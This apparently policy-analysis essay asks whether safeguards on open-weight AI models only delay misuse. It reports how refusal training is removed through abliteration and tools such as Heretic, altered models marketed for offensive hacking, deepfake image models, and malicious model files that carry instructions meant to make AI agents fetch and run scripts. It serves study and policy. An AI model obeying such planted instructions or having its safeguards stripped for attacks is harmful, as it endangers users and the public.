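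A count of files greatly overstates how many times somebody has removed a safeguard. Most of the files in the 10a Labs survey are compressed copies, which other people make so that a model fits on an ordinary computer. The survey also used a language model to sort the files, and nobody checked how often that model was wrong.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, abliterated models answered 68 percent of harmful requests, compared with 13 percent for the original models.

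Removing refusals has also become easier. Until November 2025, according to 10a Labs, it took a working knowledge of a model's internals. A free program called Heretic then reduced the job to a single command. Uploads of original altered models rose from about 89 a month to an average of about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. In its first month, Heretic produced 132 of roughly 238 new originals. The other 106 slightly exceeded the old monthly average, so the program seems to have added to the supply and not just replaced older methods.

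This suggests that the number of volunteers depends on how hard the work is. But even 89 new models a month gave everyone else more than enough to download.

### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face doesn't ban a model just because it lacks refusals. Its policy, excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, restricts content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make material that sexually exploits children or promotes terrorism. The company can remove content and suspend accounts.

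In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that someone who goes by Audnai had made and advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that Audnai still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which Audnai said refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Audnai also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on Raschka's index. Another account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware.

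Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one model and left the others. The label can't be the whole reason, since other models marketed for attacks stayed up.

People also have honest uses for models that don't refuse. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, gives the example of his staff's analysis of the July hack. The number of altered models is therefore a poor measure of misuse, and banning them all would make defenders' work somewhat harder.

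### Do takedowns help?

Deleting a model from a popular site doesn't remove the copies elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to other hosting platforms. 10a Labs reports that an account responsible for 936 compressed copies has disappeared from Hugging Face but that copies remain on other sites. Pirate Face, a site that lists open models as torrents, promises links that "can never be taken down". Torrent users pass files directly to one another, so there is no central server to switch off.

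A takedown can still make a model harder to find. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced some of them to Hugging Face. If the headline's figure is right, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared there. Others may have reappeared elsewhere. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that archives Civitai's models specifically to evade moderation.

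Convenience seems to matter a good deal. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use or recommend altered language models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic appeared, around the time that Ollama, a tool that can install a model with one command, was maturing. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face.

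The timing could be a coincidence. If it isn't, developers responded more to easy installation than to the number of altered models. In that case, making copies less convenient would deter some people even if every file stayed online. The supply of convenient copies is also concentrated, since three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed versions.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, similarly says that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering the modified model to everyone.

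A stranger's copy can also harm the person who downloads it. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five sets of malicious model files, at least four of them labelled as uncensored or abliterated. Two hid a Windows Trojan, and three contained instructions meant to make AI agents fetch and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November 2026, but one was still on Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads. A casual user may be unable to tell a safe copy from an infected one, while an organised group can limit the damage by running the copy on an isolated machine.

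### Who would do the work if it were expensive?

If removing a safeguard takes more money and time, fewer people should be willing to do it for strangers. Lin and colleagues found 562 uncensored models whose makers named their training method. Of these, 523 used cheap techniques that adjust only a small part of the model, 27 used fine-tuning of all the weights, and 12 used full training. Another 548 models were made with abliteration, which needs no training. Lin and colleagues say the heavier methods are rare because of the money and time they take.

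Those figures don't show how much hobbyists would spend if they had to, because the cheap methods worked. A business might also pay for what a hobbyist wouldn't, and a single company's purchase can then supply a whole community. Venice.ai, which sells access to uncensored models, commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model, and according to 10a Labs other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

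The number of volunteers who will remove a safeguard also depends on how many people it annoys. Refusals get in the way of fiction, sexual role-play, security work and ordinary curiosity. Lin and colleagues sorted models into ten categories by purpose. They counted 3,446 models for sexual role-play and 413 for offensive hacking, and no category was about pathogens. A hobbyist who wants a livelier chatbot has little reason to care that it lacks information about virology.

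Someone who did want to restore that knowledge would need suitable papers and a way to check the result. Anyone can check whether a model has stopped refusing by sending it a hundred forbidden requests and counting the refusals, but checking its knowledge of virology requires a virologist. An exam such as WMDP-Bio is a poor replacement, because a model can learn to pass the exam without learning the wider subject.

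This is the best reply to the download argument, but it doesn't cover experts who retrain a model for good reasons. A vaccine laboratory could restore the missing knowledge, check it properly and publish the model. That copy would be more useful to an attacker than anything a hobbyist could make. The reply is also weaker for models trained on DNA, since many of the missing sequences are public.

### What people have done with altered models

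The best-documented misuse involves images. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai labelled as imitating a particular person, downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Of the hundred most popular, 97 imitated women. Most of the models are small add-ons to a general image model. Someone can make one in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 pictures of the victim and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the models, an average of more than 5,000 downloads per uploader.

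Civitai forbids sexual images of real people on its site, but at the time it did not clearly forbid models that could make them. Hugging Face's rules are stricter, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

Some tools can be misused without alteration. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) summarises tests by AI Forensics in which seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nudes without the testers trying to get round a safeguard.

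The harm is growing. Kamachee and colleagues report that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, found 26,362 percent more photo-realistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025 than in 2024. The 2024 count must have been very low. In the United States, reports of child exploitation involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. That total also includes other offences, such as using AI to write grooming guides.

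For language models, there is good evidence that people supply tools for misuse, but much less evidence that these tools cause harm. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted a finished product. In the others, skilled users explained how to build one, and one of them shared a script for a home-made "DarkGPT". This fits the download argument, since a novice can follow the instructions without having the expert's skill. But neither study measured how many people these tools had harmed, or whether the criminals would have done just as well with other tools.

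None of these studies reports a biological attack that used an altered model. The Combating Terrorism Center article describes many of the expected terrorist uses of AI as still hypothetical. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because open-weight models became useful in biology only very recently and an attack would take time to prepare.

### What happened after Stable Diffusion 2

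Two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion also provide something close to a natural experiment on data filtering. Stability AI released the first in August 2022. Its training data contained a lot of pornography, and users could easily disable the program that screened the pictures it generated. For version 2, released that November, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data.

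The filter changed what the model produced. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that version 1.5 consistently made many unsafe images, while version 2.1 made fewer sexual ones when given explicit prompts, though prompts about art could still produce nudity. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) compared filtering with a method that steers an unfiltered model away from such content as it generates an image. Steering worked better than filtering alone, and the two together worked best. But anyone with the weights can switch the steering off, so only the filter protects against a deliberate attacker.

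People who wanted sexual images hardly used version 2. Kamachee and colleagues report more than 179,000 sexual search results on Civitai for the 1.x versions and 128 for version 2. Users could have cheaply fine-tuned version 2 to generate nudity, but these counts suggest that very few did.

Hobbyists mostly used other models instead of Stable Diffusion 2. Hawkins and colleagues found that version 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face about two years after version 2 came out. Other hobbyists moved to newer models, such as Stability AI's SDXL, which has more than 300,000 sexual results on Civitai. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and by that December 44 percent of the Flux add-ons on Civitai imitated real people. These figures give no evidence that hobbyists trained a replacement from scratch, and they had no need to with so many substitutes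 available.

Filtering therefore seems to have prevented most sexual use of one model without reducing such use overall. Even its effect on that model is uncertain, because version 2 was unpopular for other reasons. A new component for interpreting prompts meant that prompts that had worked well before produced different images, and the first filter was strict enough to remove many harmless pictures of people. The 128 results may partly reflect how few people used version 2 for anything.

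Kamachee and colleagues run a fairer test for video models, comparing a model's share of sexual content with its share of everything else. On the Reddit forums they searched, Wan 2.x accounted for 40 percent of the results in sexual forums but 16 percent in ordinary ones. Mochi 1 made up 14 percent of the ordinary model listings on Civitai and its archive, but less than 1 percent of the sexual ones. So people prefer some models for sexual content, and differences in general popularity don't fully explain that preference.

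*Image-Perfect Imperfections* found that SDXL was safer as released than the earlier versions, yet it has the most sexual results of the three. Its training data are undisclosed, so it is hard to know whether users overcame a filter or something weaker. In either case, the model's behaviour on release was a poor guide to what a large community would make with it.

### From images to hacking and biology

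Hacking is fairly similar to the image case. Many people want the ability, and they can share tools and test the output themselves. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. An attacker can run the attempts on a test machine and easily discard the failures, just as someone making a deepfake can discard a bad picture. If one developer filtered its model, hackers would probably switch to another, as the image makers did.

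Biology differs from image generation in ways that help the defender. Someone who follows a wrong laboratory instruction may lose months of work, attract attention or fall ill, and may never learn which step was wrong. An altered model that is right most of the time is therefore much less useful to them than to someone making pictures. There is also no known community of thousands of volunteers who restore the virology knowledge that a model lacks and share the results.

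Other differences help the attacker. The image makers switched models because it was convenient, whereas a person planning mass murder may tolerate a great deal of inconvenience. Deterring most attackers also achieves less if a single success could kill very large numbers of people.

Whether a filter comes before the first capable model is released may matter more than either. Stability AI filtered its second Stable Diffusion model when anyone could already download the first, so users who wanted what the filter removed could use the older model. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggested that in August 2025 no open-weight model could yet give novices serious help with biological weapons, so a filter would not have come too late then. If a model released since can give such help, attackers could use it even if the next one is filtered.

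## What should developers and governments do if safeguards only buy time?

Developers should keep building safeguards that take real effort to remove, but they shouldn't publish a model that would be too dangerous without them. Governments should use the time gained to work on defences such as DNA screening and software patching, which hinder attackers whichever model they use.

People who agree that safeguards only delay misuse disagree about what to do next. Some would still build them as one layer of protection, and some would withhold dangerous weights. Others would focus on defences outside the model, or release openly and punish misuse. Most of these approaches can be combined. The main disagreements are over who should pay and whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

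### Defences outside the model

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between policies that target the most advanced model of the day and policies that target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The most advanced model keeps getting more expensive to build, so a government can keep track of the few who can afford it. A fixed ability gets cheaper to reproduce, so a policy meant to contain it has to restrict more and more people and becomes less effective over time.

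Toner opposes trying to contain dangerous AI abilities forever, and suggests using the "adaptation buffer" instead. This is the time between learning that a dangerous ability is coming and the point when almost anyone can get it. Slower open releases and better forecasts lengthen the buffer, and a weight-level safeguard can too.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They point out that restricting models relies on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat it. Defences spread across society don't have this weakness. Free programs that search for software flaws, for example, helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker with advice from a model still needs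 materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each of these harder to get.

These defences take a lot of money and coordination, and the main objection is that governments may not build them. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that legislators have to fund them, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to act, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies with one executive decision. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had already urged more work on adaptation in 2024, as a complement to changing what models can do.

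### What a delay is worth

Suppose defences against some ability take T months to build, starting when experts first see it in a closed model. Open-weight models would normally have the ability after B months, and a safeguard delays this by another D months. The public is then exposed for

T − B − D months

or not at all if this is below zero.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes tests of the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. In September, an American developer found that the model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If defences took three years to build, this five-month head start would still leave the public exposed for 31 months. A safeguard on the open-weight model that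 held for a year would reduce this to 19 months.

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest many defences but give no timetable for them. The timings below are rough guesses.

| Area | Possible within a year | Possible within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Large companies search their code with the best AI tools and patch what they find | Hospitals, schools and power companies replace systems that no longer get patches |
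| DNA orders | The largest suppliers screen orders and customers | Several countries make screening compulsory for all suppliers |
| Public health | Governments stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring | Manufacturers build spare capacity for vaccines and treatments |
| Emergencies | Operators write plans for running essential services after a cyberattack | Operators rehearse the plans and fix the weaknesses they find |

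Some defences would take longer. Toner suggests a universal flu vaccine and antivirals that work against many viruses, and three years might only be enough to start on those.

A delay loses most of its value if governments and other defenders ignore the warning and start preparing only after the open-weight release. The safeguard then postpones the defences as well as the danger, so the public is exposed for just as long, though postponing the harm still has some value.

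Some of that time has already passed. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had begun. Parts of the buffer for hacking may already be over, and a safeguard on the next model can't undo that. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, using a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

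Toner also warns that the buffer may be too short if several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. In the second case, a safeguard that blocked only the old level of ability might give no extra time.

Some people expect defenders to need little time because closed models will stay far ahead. The forum post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast "AI 2027", who thinks superintelligent systems with access to American intelligence data would probably detect a terrorist group that was using an open-weight model. The post replies that this would require monitoring people who run open models worldwide, which no country could do alone. It adds that models had begun to help with biological weapons before any such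 systems existed to stop them. The second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on what superintelligent systems could do.

### Safeguards as one layer

Özcan and colleagues propose combining safeguards with other defences. The best argument for this is that several imperfect barriers together can stop more people than any one of them alone. To use invented figures, if a safeguard stops half of the people who would otherwise succeed and DNA screening stops half of the rest, only a quarter get through.

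That calculation assumes that the two barriers stop people independently. The attackers who get past a data filter are likely to be those who know the most biology, and they may also know how to get past DNA screening, in which case more than a quarter would succeed. But a model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge is also less able to explain how to disguise an order, so the filter could make screening work better. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

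Safeguards don't add much to the cost of training a model. The more serious objection is that they could leave the world worse off.

The danger is greatest when a developer publishes a model only because it has a safeguard. Suppose, again with invented figures, that publishing a model would do 30 units of good and, without a safeguard, 100 units of harm, so the developer plans to withhold it. Then its researchers report that a new safeguard cuts the harm to 10 units, and the developer publishes the model. If the safeguard really cuts the harm only to 70, the release does 40 units more harm than good, which is worse than having no safeguard and withholding the model.

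Developers may also learn to build safeguards that only look good in tests. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests gives developers a reason to do this. Researchers can unintentionally add to the problem if people repeat a result such as "resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning" but leave out the attacks that worked.

An honest assessment can also go out of date after the weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that anyone with a search tool gains little from a filtered model. That made sense for chatbots that answered one question at a time, but agents now help skilled programmers a great deal by doing work the programmers could have done themselves, and they may come to help biologists in the same way.

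Many developers would publish their models even without the false assurance a safeguard can give, and in their case the safeguard in the example prevents 30 units of harm. Developers who would otherwise hold back should decide whether to publish based on how the model behaves after skilled testers have tried to remove the safeguard. Researchers can help by reporting the attack that worked alongside the one that failed. None of this is a reason to stop the research, since developers also need it to learn which safeguards fail.

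Filtering can also remove knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need. A well-equipped laboratory can restore much of it, and is more likely than an attacker to have the papers and the people to check the results. A clinic in a poor country may have neither, so the loss would fall mostly on users with few resources. A developer could offer verified researchers an unfiltered model on its own servers, but they would lose some of the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive.

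Work on safeguards could also draw effort away from other defences. It probably takes few skilled people from them, because few machine-learning researchers could switch to making vaccines. Money and political attention are easier to divert. A minister who has announced a rule about model safeguards may feel less pressure to pay for disease monitoring, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

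### Withholding weights or releasing in stages

Keeping a model's weights private is the best protection against misuse of an ability that no open-weight model has yet. It works against capable attackers as well as novices, as long as nobody steals the weights.

Much of the burden of restricting open-weight models falls on honest users, including independent safety researchers and companies that want to run models on their own machines. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash estimated that replacing one such model could take six months. A ban on models already in use would affect such businesses immediately, but attackers could ignore it.

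Kapoor and Narayanan argue that closed models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available, so a government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to keep adding restrictions. It might start by restricting open weights, then require licences for hosted models, and perhaps limit what researchers could publish. They compare this with the US government's attempts to control encryption software in the 1990s, which it later abandoned. They agree with Toner that a short delay can still be useful. Their objection is much weaker against a developer that chooses to hold back one model than against a permanent system of state control.

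Releasing in stages is a compromise. The developer starts with a small group of testers, widens access, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Casper and colleagues describe several technical ways to do this:

- The developer can let people fine-tune the model on its servers and watch what they try to make.
- It can keep part of the model on its servers while the user runs the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, and nobody knows how much harder this is for large ones. Sending data back and forth also slows the model down.
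- It can lock the model to approved hardware, which few users have.
- It can encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a useful language model has.

Casper and colleagues expect malicious users to have little reason to disguise their fine-tuning data during such a trial, because the developer would want to observe them rather than block them. This seems optimistic, because a careful attacker who expects the weights to be public in three months can wait. The trial will therefore mostly show what careless people would do.

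Staged release also achieves little unless the developer is prepared to stop the release. Publishing a threshold for stopping before the trial begins would make a bad result harder to explain away. For the most dangerous abilities, Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might in future give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Any of these users could leak the weights, so this would work better with dozens of users than with thousands.

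### Open release and laws against misuse

Governments could instead punish people who use models to do harm and leave developers free to publish. This puts the burden on those responsible and lets everyone else keep the benefits of open models, which include defence against cyberattacks. The opinion article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) uses the hack of Hugging Face to argue that closed models aren't inherently safer.

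Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. A similar law could punish someone who knowingly supplies a ransomware gang with a model that doesn't refuse requests, but not someone who publishes one for novelists.

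Investigators would need ways to find the people responsible. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks hidden in a model's weights and tests that show whether one model derives from another. These could help identify an altered copy and perhaps the account that uploaded it, but not a person who ran it offline. Police would need other evidence to find that person, and heavier surveillance may be a less obvious drawback of this approach. Kapoor and Narayanan note that terrorist attacks with dynamite led to an expansion of the FBI's surveillance.

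The main objection to relying on laws against misuse is that punishment comes too late for the worst harms. Courts can deal with fraud because each offence does limited harm and many offenders want to stay out of prison. The threat of prison is much less likely to deter someone who is willing to die, or who lives where the police won't act. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. Laws against misuse are necessary under every strategy, but they are a poor substitute for prevention if one attack could kill thousands of people.

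### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) confirms that open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork unless their model has systemic risk. If it does, they must assess and reduce that risk, as developers of closed models must.

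The Commission also doesn't let developers avoid the systemic-risk class by pointing to their safeguards, an argument that could have encouraged false assurance. Developers can use safeguards only to help meet the duties that come with the class.

The computing threshold leaves out some strong models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half that much computing. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

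Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. The code calls for protections that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the developer plans to distribute the model. Its examples include filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and not publishing the weights at first. It doesn't specify how many training steps or how much spending a safeguard should withstand.

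Two other requirements in the code suit safeguards that only buy time. Developers must leave a safety margin in case someone gets round their protections. They must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. An open-weight developer could state, for example, that its reasons hold only until a comparable unprotected model costs less than $1 million to train. But some of the code's remedies, such as withdrawing or recalling a model, don't work once people have copies of the weights.

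The code also contains a version of the substitute argument. Developers don't have to follow its rules on protecting weights from theft if a more capable open-weight model already exists.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

Someone who modifies a model can legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, fixed thresholds apply.

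| Original model | Modifier becomes the provider above | If the original computing is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, no systemic risk | One third of the original training computing | One third of 10²³ operations |
| With systemic risk | One third of the original training computing | One third of 10²⁵ operations |

People who remove safeguards will almost never reach these levels. The longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would have had to be about 600 times longer to reach them, and abliteration needs no training.

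The Commission justifies the test partly on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee what a small change can do, including the cheap removal of a safeguard, though the guidelines don't state this outright. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, but developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

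### American proposals

The House committees' report states that people can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model "for a few thousand dollars in compute". Its recommendations come under five headings: building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats and strengthening defences, punishing illicit extraction from American models, and setting lasting rules with allies. These headings fit the strategy of defending society better than that of making safeguards harder to remove.

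Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This could persuade honest businesses to change suppliers, but it wouldn't stop attackers from using Chinese models. New American models without strong safeguards would also give attackers more to choose from.

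Three broader bills, none of which is law, would let the government block dangerous models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring approval before a developer can release an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

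Blocking an open-weight model does little once the weights are released, so approval before release matters more than it does for a closed model. A bill would also have to require the regulator to judge the model after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards. Otherwise, good refusal training might be enough for the model to pass.

### A mandate binds only those it can reach

The EU can regulate many foreign developers because its rules apply to anyone who places a model on the European market, which includes uploading the weights to a public site where people in Europe can download them. But a foreign developer can explicitly exclude Europe from its distribution. If another company builds the model into a product for sale in Europe, that company becomes the legal provider. This protects the product's customers, but an attacker in Europe can still download the weights.

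American rules would have a similar gap. When the lawmakers behind the House report began their inquiry, they warned that safeguards may not carry over to models that foreign companies train on the outputs of American ones, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. A strict American mandate could therefore make American open-weight models safer while the most capable unprotected model came from another country.

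China's rules could matter more, since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported policy analysts' warnings that Chinese regulation might soon change. The House report also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If China, the United States and the EU all agreed to require developers to filter the same dangerous biology out of training data, an attacker would have far fewer new models to switch to. Such an agreement would help most with dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has yet.
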